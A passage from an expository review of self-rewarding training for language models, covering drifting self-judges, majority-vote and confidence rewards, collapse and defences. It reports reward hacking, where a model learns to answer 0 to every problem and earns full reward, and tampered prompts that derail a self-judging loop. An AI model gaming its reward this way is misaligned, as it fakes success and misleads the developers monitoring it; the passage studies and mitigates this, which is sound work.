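$$\big\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big\rVert \;\le\; C\,\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the internal representations of the preferred and rejected answers, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the pair. As the representations approach each other, the bound approaches zero. The proof treats answers as points that can vary continuously, which is only an approximation for text.

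A smaller gradient doesn't necessarily slow learning. Wilson and colleagues point out that an adaptive optimiser, which scales each step relative to the size of recent gradients, largely undoes a uniform shrinkage. Wrong labels may be a more serious problem. Judges make more mistakes on close pairs, so the error rate probably rises as the answers converge, and larger steps can't correct those mistakes.

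In this experiment the narrowing gap did not stop progress. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 6.0% before the loop and 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% after successive rounds. Wang and colleagues argue that it would have improved more with clearer contrasts. Their method supplies these by bringing in answers from an earlier and a later version of the model:

1. The current model and the original supervised model each write seven answers to a prompt. The current model scores all 14.
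2. The current model's best answer becomes the preferred one. The lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO trains a temporary "future" model on these pairs.
4. The future model writes seven more answers, which the current model scores. If the best of them beats the existing preferred answer, it takes its place.
5. DPO trains the current model on the revised pairs, and the result starts the next round.

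Each round involves two DPO runs, so the researchers compared two rounds of this method with four of the usual loop. GPT-4o did the evaluation. These are the AlpacaEval 2.0 results after the final round:

| Model | Usual loop, win rate | New method, win rate | Usual loop, length-controlled | New method, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.4% | 8.2% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 29.4% | 19.9% | 27.9% |
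| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9% | 33.7% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.1% | 35.9% | 21.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 35.2% | 25.5% | 30.6% |

The three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters clearly did better with the new method. For the smallest model, the whole improvement disappeared after correcting for answer length. Using old answers as the rejected ones can teach a model whatever distinguishes new answers from old, including length. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote longer answers under the new method, but most of its gain remained after the correction.

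Almost all the benefit came from the original model's answers. When Wang and colleagues left out the future model and added only these answers over four rounds, Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 29.1%, compared with 29.4% for the full method. This makes sense if close pairs are the problem, because a weaker model's answer is easier to recognise as worse. Wang and colleagues note that their method amplifies the improvement from self-judging, so it would not work where self-judging fails to improve the model at all.

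### Measuring the judge as it changes

Wang and colleagues changed the answers and left the judge to evolve with the model. But an update meant to improve the answers also changes how the model judges, because the same weights do both jobs. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, studied this effect by tracking self-reward fidelity, the judge's agreement with gold labels on the model's current answers. They define it as

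$$\text{SRF}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,1-|o(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y)|\,\big]$$

where $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the model's score for its own answer and $o(x,y)$ is the gold score, both between 0 and 1. The average runs over prompts from the dataset and answers from the current model. Like accuracy, fidelity can be high for a judge that simply approves everything, if most of the answers are good.

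Zhu and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their main experiments used questions from SafeRLHF, a dataset for training models to answer safely. The judging prompt required answers to refuse harmful requests directly and to respond to harmless questions ethically, without dangerous information. GPT-5 supplied the gold labels, and the researchers measured answer quality as the share of answers that GPT-5 judged safe. They used the usual loop, with five answers to each prompt.

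Over three rounds of self-judging, Llama-3.1-8B's answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2% and its fidelity from 84.8% to 91.1%. To test how much these gains depended on the judge, the researchers either reversed a random share of the first round's correct verdicts or corrected a random share of its wrong ones, keeping the model and training recipe the same. Reversing 5%, 10% and 15% of the correct verdicts lowered the initial fidelity to 80.6%, 76.3% and 72.1%, respectively.

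Small changes in the first round had large effects on answer quality by the third. At 80.6% fidelity, quality ended 0.3 points above its starting value. At 76.3% it ended 6.1 points below, and at 72.1% it ended 13.3 points below. When the researchers reversed 80% of the correct verdicts, quality fell to 11.6%. Correcting wrong verdicts raised final quality to as much as 95.6%.

Zhu and colleagues call the range from 80.6% to 72.1% a phase-transition region, though the term may suggest a sharper boundary than a few noise levels can establish. The loop improved the model with its original labels but stopped doing so after about one in twenty of its correct verdicts had been reversed.

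### Separating wrong labels from the loop

Wrong labels would harm a model even if the judge were fixed, so Zhu and colleagues ran each experiment in two versions to isolate the effect of a changing judge. Both versions began with the same model, prompts, answers and altered labels, so they shared the first update. In later rounds, the current model judged the answers in the usual version, while a frozen copy of the initial model judged them in the control. In both versions, the trained model kept writing new answers, and the researchers altered no more labels.

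The table shows changes in answer quality in percentage points. The effect of the first update is the total change minus the change in later rounds.

| Fidelity of the first labels | First update, shared by both versions | Later rounds, current model as judge | Later rounds, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
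| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1% fidelity, the model lost only half a point in the first update. It then lost another 12.8 points when it judged its own answers, but only 0.1 when the frozen judge did. Both versions started from the same weights after the first update, up to small numerical differences. The first update must therefore have harmed the model's judging far more than its answers, which got much worse only after the model trained on its new verdicts.

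This is the clearest evidence so far that the loop itself can amplify errors, but it comes from one model on one safety task, and the decline was not perfectly regular. At 67.8% initial fidelity, the loss after the first update was 9.2 points, smaller than the loss at 72.1%. The frozen judge again kept the loss below half a point.

### Why random errors can outlast the first update

The first updates in the table agree quite well with the findings of Wilson and colleagues, although the results seem to conflict with them at first. Wilson and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 30% of the labels left the direction of a single update intact. In the table, the answers still improved by 1.1 points when nearly a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. They became much worse when 83% were wrong, as the theory of random flips predicts when most verdicts are wrong.

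Wilson and colleagues flipped gold labels, which come from an answer key that training can't change. In a self-rewarding loop, by contrast, a flipped label can alter the judge, which then labels every prompt in the next round. Errors that began independently may therefore become shared errors, which don't cancel out. This is a plausible explanation of Zhu and colleagues' results, but they did not test whether the later errors favoured particular kinds of answer.

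The experiments also differ in task, training method and measurement. Wilson and colleagues used mathematics and GRPO, and measured the direction of an update. Zhu and colleagues used safety questions and DPO, and measured the quality of the answers after training. The flipped verdicts in Zhu and colleagues' experiment were also less evenly spread. About 90% of the answers were safe, so at least 88% of the correct verdicts must have been "safe", and flipping those verdicts marked good answers as bad. A good answer marked as bad will often be paired with another good answer, and the gold labels favour neither. The share of wrong verdicts is therefore only a rough guide to the share of wrong preference pairs.

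A fixed source of labels doesn't guarantee a stable run either. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments that flipped rewards throughout training on mathematics. With the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B, which Zhu and colleagues used for their frozen-judge control, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped. Their control included deliberately altered labels in only one round.

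### How one update can change both roles

Zhu and colleagues describe the link between answering and judging with two gradients. Let $L_{\text{AQ}}$ be a loss that falls as the model learns to write answers that the gold labels favour. Let $L_{\text{SRF}}$ be a loss that falls as the model learns to give verdicts that match the gold labels. Their gradients are $g_{\text{AQ}}$ and $g_{\text{SRF}}$. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the answers changes the judging loss by approximately

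$$-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{SRF}},\,g_{\text{AQ}}\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive if the gradients point partly in the same direction and negative if they point partly in opposite directions. The first proposition covers the favourable case:

$$\langle g_{\text{AQ}},\,g_{\text{SRF}}\rangle > 0 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; L_{\text{SRF}}(\theta-\eta\,g_{\text{AQ}}) < L_{\text{SRF}}(\theta) \quad\text{for small enough } \eta$$

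If answering better and judging better require similar changes to a model's weights, a small update that improves its answers also improves its judgement.

The second proposition replaces $g_{\text{AQ}}$ with $\tilde g_{\text{AQ}}$, the gradient that results from unreliable self-generated labels. If that gradient conflicts with better judging, so that $\langle g_{\text{SRF}},\,\tilde g_{\text{AQ}}\rangle \le -\gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$, then

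$$L_{\text{SRF}}(\theta-\eta\,\tilde g_{\text{AQ}}) > L_{\text{SRF}}(\theta) \quad\text{for}\quad 0<\eta<\frac{2\gamma}{K\,\lVert\tilde g_{\text{AQ}}\rVert^2}$$

Here $K$ is an upper bound on how quickly the gradient of the judging loss can change. A step within this range makes the judge worse, so its labels for the next round are worse too.

Both propositions follow almost directly from the definition of a gradient, so their relevance depends on whether real gradients meet the conditions. Zhu and colleagues found that, in most of the model's layers and attention heads, the gradient for better answers pointed partly in the same direction as the gradient for better judging. In a run that was failing, the gradient from the model's own labels pointed partly the other way. The propositions cover only one small step on a fixed batch of answers. They don't prove that wrong labels will reverse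 the gradient or that a loop will collapse after several rounds, and the researchers leave both questions open.

### A smaller model that declined without interference

Llama-3.2-3B got much worse over three rounds of self-judging, even though nobody had altered its prompts or labels. Its answer quality on the safety task fell from 88.6% to 45.4%, and its fidelity fell from 71.8% to 44.4%. Giving more weight to preference pairs on which successive rounds agreed reduced the damage, but the result was still only 56.4%.

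The model's initial fidelity seems to have been too low. When Zhu and colleagues corrected some of its wrong verdicts, raising fidelity to between 74.6% and 77.4%, answer quality stopped improving and sometimes fell with further rounds. With more corrections, the loop improved the model for one or two rounds before levelling off. The model's initial answers were almost as good as those of Llama-3.1-8B, so it would not have been possible to tell from answer quality alone which model could safely train on its own verdicts.

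At the end of the decline, fidelity and answer quality were almost equal. A judge that approved everything would produce this result, because it would be right as often as the answers were good. The figures fit the pattern in the previous section, where self-judging models came to accept most of their wrong answers, but the figures don't prove that the judge had become this lenient. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) describes a similar drift towards rewarding too many answers when the reward depends on agreement between a model's own samples.

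The threshold depends on the task as well as the model. On ARC, a set of science questions, Qwen3-4B began with a fidelity of 78.5% and its answer quality rose from 32.2% to 34.6%. Llama-3.1-8B began the safety task with a slightly higher fidelity but made almost no progress. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.2 3B neither collapsed nor gained much from the usual loop on general requests, and its win rate went from 2.9% before training to 3.4% after four rounds.

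A developer can estimate fidelity from a fairly small number of gold labels. For one trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, the estimates had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points with 32 labelled answers and 1.1 points with 256. The smaller sample would reveal a severe decline, but it could easily miss the difference between 84.8% and 80.6%, which separated a useful loop from one that barely improved the model. The developer would still need to know the threshold for that model and task, and so far the only way to find it is to run the loop.

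### Protecting the judge during training

Freezing the judge prevents training from either damaging or improving it. Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise, Projection Decoupling Defense, which weakens the parts of each update that would change the model's verdicts.

The method starts with 16 fixed questions and answers, called probes. For each probe, the researchers compute a verdict score, which is the log-probability that the judge calls the answer safe minus the log-probability that it calls it unsafe. The gradient of this score gives the direction in which a change to the weights would affect the verdict most. At the start of every round, the method computes these directions for all 16 probes. It then adjusts each change $\Delta$ that the optimiser proposes for the weights:

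$$\hat\Delta = \Delta - \alpha\,QQ^{\top}\Delta$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the 16 gradients, so $QQ^{\top}\Delta$ is the part of the update that would alter the verdict scores. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that part to remove. The default of 0.5 roughly halves the change in the probes' verdict scores. The algebra resembles the correction that Fein and colleagues used to remove biases from reward models, but this method acts on weight updates instead of internal activations. It requires no gold labels.

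The method helped most where the ordinary loop failed. Llama-3.2-3B finished with an answer quality of 84.4%, compared with 45.4% in the ordinary loop, and a fidelity of 67.9%, compared with 44.4%. Both scores were still below their starting values. For the three models that improved in the ordinary loop, the method lowered final answer quality by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

Zhu and colleagues also showed that someone who controls only the training prompts can make a stable loop fail. The table shows how well different methods protected Llama-3.1-8B over three rounds, from a starting answer quality of 89.9%.

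| Method | Final quality, ordinary prompts | Final quality, tampered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loop | 92.2% | 74.5% |
| Projection, α = 0.5 | 91.9% | 85.2% |
| Projection, α = 1 | 90.5% | 85.5% |
| Frozen judge | 91.5% | 87.7% |

Compared with freezing the judge, letting it change freely raised the score by only 0.7 points with ordinary prompts and lowered the score by 13.2 points with tampered ones. For this model and task, a frozen judge is a strong and much simpler alternative to projection. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a fixed copy of the initial model as the judge for open-ended tasks, to keep the feedback stable. Projection still has some advantages. With ordinary prompts, it let the judge's fidelity rise to 89.9%, while the frozen judge's stayed at 84.8%. With Qwen-2.5-7B and tampered prompts, projection also finished ahead, at 81.7% against 79.4%. The researchers caution that the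 differences in their comparison on Llama-3.1-8B may not be statistically significant.

The benefit depends on which directions are removed, not merely on making smaller updates. On Llama-3.1-8B with tampered prompts, shrinking every update to the size of the projected ones left answer quality 5.8 points lower than projection did. Removing random directions instead of those from the probes left it 5.3 points lower.

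The main drawback of projection is that it suppresses good changes to the judge along with bad ones. Zhu and colleagues used separate gold labels to classify the changes it removed in the third round, measuring each share by squared size. With tampered prompts, 76% of the removed change would have made the judge worse and 15% would have made it better. With ordinary prompts, 40% would have made it worse and 45% would have made it better. Telling harmful changes from useful ones during training would require the gold labels that self-judging is meant to avoid.

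With 16 probes, each round took only 2.4% longer and needed about 4 GB more GPU memory and 13 GB more system memory. But the gain depends on how well the probes suit the task. Probes from the safety dataset raised answer quality by 10.7 points on tampered safety prompts, but by only 2.8 points on a test of general knowledge and 3.2 on ARC.

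## Agreement and confidence as rewards

Majority-vote rewards score an answer by whether it matches the model's most frequent answer, and confidence rewards score it by how probable it is under the model. Neither requires the model to judge answers, so both avoid the problem of a drifting judge. However, they still depend on the model's current weights, so they shift with every update, as self-judged labels do.

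### One question, ten samples

Suppose a model answers the same question ten times. Six answers are 12, which is correct, and four are 15. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to each 12 and 0 to each 15. The average reward is 0.6, and GRPO subtracts it from each reward, which leaves +0.4 for each 12 and −0.6 for each 15.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, study questions with a fixed list of short answers and no written reasoning. In that setting, the push on the logit of an answer $a$ (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is

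$$\xi_a = \frac{N_a}{G}\Big(\mathbb{1}\{a=L\} - \frac{N_L}{G}\Big)$$

where $G$ is the number of samples, $N_a$ is the number that gave answer $a$, and $L$ is the most frequent answer. For 12 the push is 0.6 × 0.4 = +0.24, and for 15 it is 0.4 × (−0.6) = −0.24. With a step size of 1, the probability of 12 rises from 60% to 71%. If later votes match the probabilities exactly, it then goes to 79% and 84%. The push shrinks as the samples come to agree. When all ten are the same, they all earn the same reward, and the question has no further effect on training.

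If the right answer is instead in the minority, with four samples giving 12 and six giving 15, the numbers are the same with the roles reversed, so the probability of 12 falls from 40% to 29%, then 21%, then 16%. An answer key would have pushed 12 up by 0.24 and 15 down by 0.24, but the majority vote pushes 12 down and 15 up by the same amount.

Real votes are noisier than this. If the model gives 12 with probability 60% and 15 otherwise, a group of ten samples will have a majority for 15 about 17% of the time and a tie 20% of the time. A few unlucky groups early on can therefore make the wrong answer the more likely one.

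### Sharpening

The usual confidence reward is the log-probability of the answer, $r(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$. In the formula behind DPO, the optimal model multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If the reward is the log of that same probability, the result is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With β at 1, each round squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two answers start at 60% and 40%, they move to 69% and 31% after one round, 84% and 16% after two, and 96% and 4% after three. With β at 0.1, a single round raises the more likely answer from 60% to 99%. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so if the right answer starts at 40%, each round makes it less likely.

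Sharpening is training that moves probability towards the answers a model already rates highest. Huang, Block and colleagues named it in *Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism* (December 2024), where they proposed it as a driver of self-improvement. A model may rate a good answer above every other and still seldom write it, because the rest of the probability is spread over thousands of alternatives. A developer could draw many samples and keep the most probable one. Sharpening trains the model to write that answer on the first attempt, which removes the need for the search but adds no information about which answer is right.

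Agreement and confidence can favour different answers from the same samples, because a majority vote counts final answers while log-probability scores the whole text. Suppose the right answer is 12, and the model reaches it by six different derivations, each with probability 0.1, but reaches 15 by a single derivation with probability 0.4. The vote favours 12 by 60% to 40%. One round of sharpening squares the probability of each derivation, which gives 12 a total of 0.06 and 15 a total of 0.16, so the model then gives the right answer only 27% of the time. A confidence reward can therefore move a wrong answer ahead of a right one whose probability is spread over many derivations.

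### A guarantee of confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse repeated rounds of training with the log-probability reward. In every round the model writes $n$ pairs of answers, and a loss similar to DPO fits the difference in their scores to the difference in their log-probabilities. The analysis turns on a quantity they call the policy condition number:

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^{*}(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

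Here $y_t^{*}(x)$ is the answer that the model at round $t$ considers most probable. κ is 2 if that answer always has a probability of 50%, and 100 if the probability is always 1%. κ can be very large for long answers. If the most probable token has a probability of 90% at every step, a 100-token answer made of those tokens has a probability of about 0.00003, which makes κ about 38,000.

A single round can fail when κ is large. Fu and colleagues prove that there are cases in which, whatever the algorithm,

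$$\Pr_x\Big[\pi_1(y_1^{*}(x)\mid x)\le \tfrac12\Big] \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\,\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the trained model's most likely answer has a probability of at most one half. $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce, and the symbol ≳ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. If $\kappa_0\log|\Pi|$ were 100, the formula would give a failure rate of about 10% with 10,000 samples and 1% with a million. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't predict the failure rate of an ordinary model.

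The threshold of one half matters because a model that picks the most likely token at each step can miss its most likely answer when that answer's probability is below one half. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.4 to the only answer starting with "A" and 0.3 to each of two answers starting with "B". It would pick "B" first, because the total probability of "B" is 0.6, and would then produce an answer with a probability of 0.3 instead of the one with 0.4.

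For $T$ rounds, Fu and colleagues prove an upper bound on failure:

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^{*}(x)\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt n}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \sqrt{\kappa_0}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

- $1-\delta$ is the confidence required, for instance 0.9.
- $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite answer and its nearest rival, over all prompts and rounds.
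- $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite answer on any prompt in any round.

The starting model's condition number appears only in $B_T$, which decays exponentially with the number of rounds. With 10,000 samples a round and $c$ at 0.01, each extra round divides $B_T$ by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start, and that this explains why self-rewarding works.

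The conclusion is stronger than the bound supports. The constant $c$ is a minimum over all rounds, including the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The decaying term $B_T$ is therefore never larger than $A$, which does not decay. If the starting model has very low confidence on even one prompt, $c$ is small and the bound is weak, however many rounds follow. Taking the minimum over later rounds only would avoid this, but would require assuming that the later models are confident, which is close to what the theorem is meant to prove.

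A more basic limit is that the theorem does not measure correctness. It bounds the chance that the model gives too little probability to its own top-ranked answer, and the formula contains no gold labels. A model that answered "0" to every question would have a condition number of 1, the best possible value. The theorem guarantees only that the model will settle on an answer, although Fu and colleagues describe it as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its biases.

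### How much agreement has gained

If a model's most common answers are usually right, making it more confident in them will improve its accuracy. The best-known test of this is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on a benchmark's own questions and rewards answers that match the model's majority vote. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and also trained the model on the same questions with the correct answers as labels.

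| Test | Before training | Majority-vote reward | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| AMC (competition problems) | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |

The model gained 21 points on MATH-500 without any labels, which is impressive. A model that trains on a test's answers can memorise them, so the last column is not a fair ceiling. But the shortfall from that column grows on harder tests, as one would expect if the majority answer is wrong more often on them. On AIME 2024, agreement among the samples rose much faster when the rewards came from voting than when they came from correct labels. Agreement reached its limit after about 125 steps, and accuracy then stopped rising too.

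Agreement can also be a better signal than the model's own verdicts. In *SeRL*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a model starts from 500 mathematics problems, writes new ones in the same style, and trains on them with majority-vote rewards. The researchers compared this with the usual self-rewarding loop, which uses DPO. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500:

| Round | Majority-vote reward | Self-judged DPO |
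|---|---|---|
| Start | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 1 | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| 2 | 50.4% | 38.3% |
| 3 | 52.6% | 32.7% |

The two methods differ in their training algorithms as well as their rewards, so the reward may not account for the whole difference. The difference was much smaller with the larger Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Voting raised its score from 74.2% to 75.8%, while self-judging lowered it to 71.6%. After three rounds of voting, the Llama model also scored higher than a version trained with correct answers for only one round, which reached 49.7%. After one round each, the version trained with correct answers scored slightly higher.

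SeRL keeps only the model-written questions on which agreement among the model's answers falls within a chosen range, because the model learns nothing from a question when its answers are unanimous, and the majority answer is unreliable when they are scattered. When Fang and colleagues removed this filter, the model learned to exploit the reward.

### Improvement, then collapse

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, June 2025) points out that a model can easily exploit a reward based on majority vote by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. Its answers then always agree, so it receives the full reward each time.

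Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, later saw this happen. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 1,000 science problems with majority-vote rewards. Test accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846 the model was giving 0 as its final answer to every problem. The paper prints two of these answers, both of which earned the full reward. In one, the model correctly calculates that a solution contains 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. In the other, it writes the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answers 0.

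The model could evidently still do these problems, but its final answers no longer followed from its working. The reward depended only on the final answer. A developer watching the reward alone would have seen nearly perfect results.

Earlier work had reported the same pattern. Shafayat and colleagues (2025), cited by Rahman and colleagues, found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that prolonged training on such rewards can end in reward hacking and collapse. In *RESTRAIN*, by Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), a run of TTRL on 14,000 mathematics problems improved Qwen3-4B-Base at first but collapsed after only 50 steps.

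The starting model strongly affects whether a run collapses. Rahman and colleagues trained several models with majority-vote rewards, and only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had been trained on a trillion extra tokens of mathematical text, made lasting gains. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics as its reward went up.

Confidence was a worse reward than agreement. The researchers tested self-certainty, which is higher when the model's predictions are concentrated on a few tokens. Performance collapsed in every setting, even for the mathematics model, which collapsed after about 200 steps. However, Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which a plain log-probability reward beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks, so the results may depend on the measure of confidence and the length of training.

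Rahman and colleagues then tried to make the Llama model trainable. They took its base version, continued its pre-training on 52 billion tokens of mathematics, and fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with full written reasoning. Majority-vote rewards then improved the model, but they brought no such improvement when the fine-tuning used only the final solutions to the same problems. The model fine-tuned on full reasoning also produced reasoning that supported its answers more often, and the researchers think this is why the rewards worked. The preparation still relied on labels, because the researchers had kept only the examples whose reasoning led to the correct answer.

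Zhang and colleagues try to stop the shortcut by rewarding the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. After each step of a solution, they measure the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer. Consistency is the share of steps after which the solution's own final answer is the most probable candidate. Volatility is how late in the solution a different candidate is last the most probable. If a five-step solution's own answer is the most probable after every step except the second, its consistency is 0.8 and its volatility is 0.2. Correct solutions tended to have high consistency and low volatility, so they reward that pattern and add a bonus for exploring less probable steps.

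With this method, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 rose from 47.0% to 51.2%, compared with 51.8% when correct labels were used. The sucrose solution above would presumably receive a lower reward, because its working points to 68.4. But a solution whose working consistently points to a wrong answer still receives a high reward.

### How early the outcome is settled

Individual questions can lock into a wrong answer long before the whole model collapses. Hwang and colleagues count a question as locked in once one answer reaches a probability of 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in, and the locked-in answer remained the most probable one in every case.

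They show that the winner emerges from a short race between the leading answers near the start. In the simplest case, where each answer has a logit of its own that no other answer affects, the chance that the runner-up wins is approximately

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx \Phi^{c}\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar\sigma}\right)$$

- $\zeta_0$ is the gap between the two leading logits at the start.
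- $\eta$ is the effective step size.
- $\bar\sigma$ measures the noise that the votes add over the course of the race.
- $\Phi^{c}(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$.

If the noise $\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar\sigma$ is twice the starting gap, the runner-up wins 31% of the time. Cutting the step size to a quarter halves the noise and lowers that chance to 16%. Smaller steps therefore make training more likely to preserve the model's initial preference, which helps only if that preference is right.

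Answers in a real network share weights, so lowering the logit of one answer also changes the logits of others. If lowering D tends to lower B but not A, and A and B are nearly tied, votes against D favour A. Hwang and colleagues measured these links before training and used them to predict the winners on 500 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The mean squared error of their predictions was 0.057 to 0.084 lower than that of a statistical model they had fitted to the actual outcomes. The simple formula, which ignores the links, matched the outcomes only when they multiplied its step size by 12 to 40.

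A developer could use such predictions to find questions whose outcome is still open and use a few gold labels on them. Qwen2.5-1.5B's leading answer was wrong and its runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions. However, the models in these experiments answered with a single letter and no reasoning, and the theory may not apply to long solutions, where many different texts can lead to the same answer.

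### Can a vote teach a model anything new?

Researchers disagree about where the gains come from. On one view, voting can only reinforce what the model already prefers on each question. Fang and colleagues describe the aim of their reward similarly, as getting from one answer the accuracy that used to require a majority vote over many. If voting does no more than this, the trained model cannot exceed the original model's majority-vote accuracy. The arithmetic of the ten samples supports this view, as does the run by Wilson and colleagues described earlier, in which the accuracy of single answers improved far more than that of the most frequent answer.

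The opposing view is that training on some questions can improve answers to others, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. If training strengthens a sound method on questions where the model's majority answer is right, the model may then use that method on questions where its majority answer is wrong. Wilson and colleagues' gradient measurements support this view, since the update from a whole batch made correct answers more likely on most of the questions where the majority answer was wrong.

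Improvement on new questions does not by itself show that a model's judgement has improved. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, TTRL raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on MATH-500 from 68.0% to 76.3% after training on other problems, so some effect of the training carried over. But that effect may have been a general tendency to give the most probable answer more often, which would raise accuracy on new questions without changing which answer the model prefers on any of them.

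Hwang and colleagues tested the effect of shared weights more directly by training on questions separately and in sets. The answer that initially led won 83% of the time when its question was trained on alone, but only 68% in sets of 64 questions. Training on other questions can therefore change which answer wins. But the new winner can replace a right answer as easily as a wrong one, so this doesn't show that training on questions together improves accuracy.

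The collapse to 0 is also hard to explain if training on each question only reinforces the model's preferred answer to that question. A model whose working gives 68.4 grams is unlikely to have preferred 0 at the start. The habit of answering 0 must have spread from other questions through the shared weights. The claim that voting only reinforces existing preferences therefore describes training on a single question well, but it is wrong for a network trained on many questions at once.

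How training on some questions affects a model's answers to others seems to depend on what the model learned beforehand. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced the correct label on some questions with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% of the labels wrong, whereas Llama models got clearly worse once 50% were wrong. Llama's training reward in mathematics hardly changed with the share of wrong labels, which suggests that it was memorising the answers it was given. Training can help a model with related questions when it solves them by a common method rather than memorising each answer.

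### Giving minority answers some weight

RESTRAIN, the method of Yu and colleagues, tries to delay the moment when a model commits itself. It makes three changes to majority voting:

1. Every distinct answer takes a turn as the supposed correct one, and the method adds up the resulting updates with weights that increase with the answers' share of the votes.
2. If fewer than three of 16 samples agree, the method treats them all as wrong and makes every one less probable.
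3. Each question has a fixed weight, based on how strongly the original model's samples agreed, so that uncertain questions count for less.

The weight of answer $j$ is

$$w_j = \frac{g(f_j)}{\sum_{\ell} g(f_\ell)}$$

where $f_j$ is its share of the votes and $g$ is an increasing function. To see the effect, take $g(f)=f$, which makes each weight equal to the vote share. (Yu and colleagues use a bell-shaped curve.) In the example with six votes for 12 and four for 15, treating 12 as correct pushes its logit by +0.24, and treating 15 as correct pushes it by −0.24. The weighted sum is 0.6 × 0.24 − 0.4 × 0.24, or about +0.05, a fifth of the push from a majority vote. The leader still gains, even if it is wrong, but much more slowly.

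With more answers, the weighted rule can also raise the runner-up. Suppose the votes split 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1. A majority vote pushes the leader up by 0.24 and the runner-up down by 0.12. Under the weighted rule, the leader gains 0.048, the runner-up gains 0.006, and each answer with one vote loses 0.018. Training therefore removes the single-vote answers first, while the top two stay close. This leaves time for training on other questions to change which of them leads, though the rule itself does not favour the right answer.

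The table shows average accuracy over six tests, four in mathematics and two mainly in science, after training on 14,000 mathematics problems. The second model, OctoThinker, is Llama 3.1 8B with further training. The fixed majority labels are a remedy from Shafayat and colleagues, who count the votes before training and never update them.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base |
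|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 19.2% |
| TTRL | 42.2% | 30.6% |
| Fixed majority labels | 43.1% | 32.8% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% | 35.8% |
| Correct labels | 51.4% | 39.6% |

RESTRAIN also avoided the sudden collapse that ended the TTRL run. Removing the weighting of answers made training collapse, and the Qwen model's average fell to 37.5%, slightly below its starting point. Giving all answers equal weight made training collapse sooner, because rare answers are mostly wrong. Without the penalty for low agreement, the average was 42.1%, about the same as with TTRL.

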